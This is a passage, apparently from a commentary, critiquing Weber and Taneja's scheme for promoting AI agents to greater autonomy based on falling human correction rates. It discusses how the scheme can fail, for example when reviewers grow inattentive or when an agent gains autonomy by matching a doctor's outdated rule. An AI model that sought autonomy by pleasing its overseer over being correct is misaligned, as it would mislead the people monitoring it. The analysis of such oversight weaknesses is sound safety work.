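| Autonomous | Do the work itself, under monitoring | Steps in when there is an exception |

The agent needs only a person's permission to leave the first tier after a period of observation. Every later promotion requires both a person's permission and evidence from the agent's outputs. The system divides these outputs into batches and records the share of each batch that the person had to correct. For the latest batch, that share must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the developers have a validated way of scoring quality, enough of the outputs must also pass that test.

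Suppose the doctor corrects 12, 9, 6 and then 4 reports in successive batches of 50, so the correction rate falls from 24 to 8 per cent. If the limit is 10 per cent, the agent qualifies for promotion, and the doctor can decide whether to promote it. If the rate later rises too far, or the cases become too unlike the earlier ones, the system immediately withdraws the agent's autonomy for that skill without waiting for her decision.

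The rule requires an agent to improve on its earlier correction rate, so an agent that needs one correction in every batch of 50 never qualifies, even if 2 per cent is a very good rate. An agent that never needs correction has no room to improve. One easy fix would be to drop the requirement once the rate is very low.

A harder problem is that corrections may become rarer because the doctor has stopped looking carefully. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend checking reviewers from time to time. The hospital could slip ten reports with known errors into her pile. If she caught only four of them, or 40 per cent, then her 4 corrections in a batch of 50 would suggest about 10 real errors, a rate of 20 per cent instead of 8. The problem gets worse at the highest tier, where she sees only exceptions, so the system has fewer corrections on which to base a demotion.

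Weber and Taneja's pilot doesn't test any of this, and no agent in it earned or lost autonomy. They gave a Qwen model 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a Gemma model rated the answers on qualities such as how well they reflected a particular professional's method. The average rating was 0.717 out of 1 when Qwen could only look up the professional's material, and 0.957 once the system had turned that material into explicit guidance. Both averages rely on a single model's ratings and have no confidence intervals.

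The proposal also measures success mainly by agreement with the person in charge. An agent that had learned the doctor's outdated rule would need fewer corrections and gain autonomy sooner than one that had learned the correct rule. The scoring requirement could prevent this if the hospital scored the agent against biopsies and follow-up scans, but Weber and Taneja make it optional. The doctor's corrections may be as good a standard as any for skills that depend on what people want, such as choosing how much detail a report should give.
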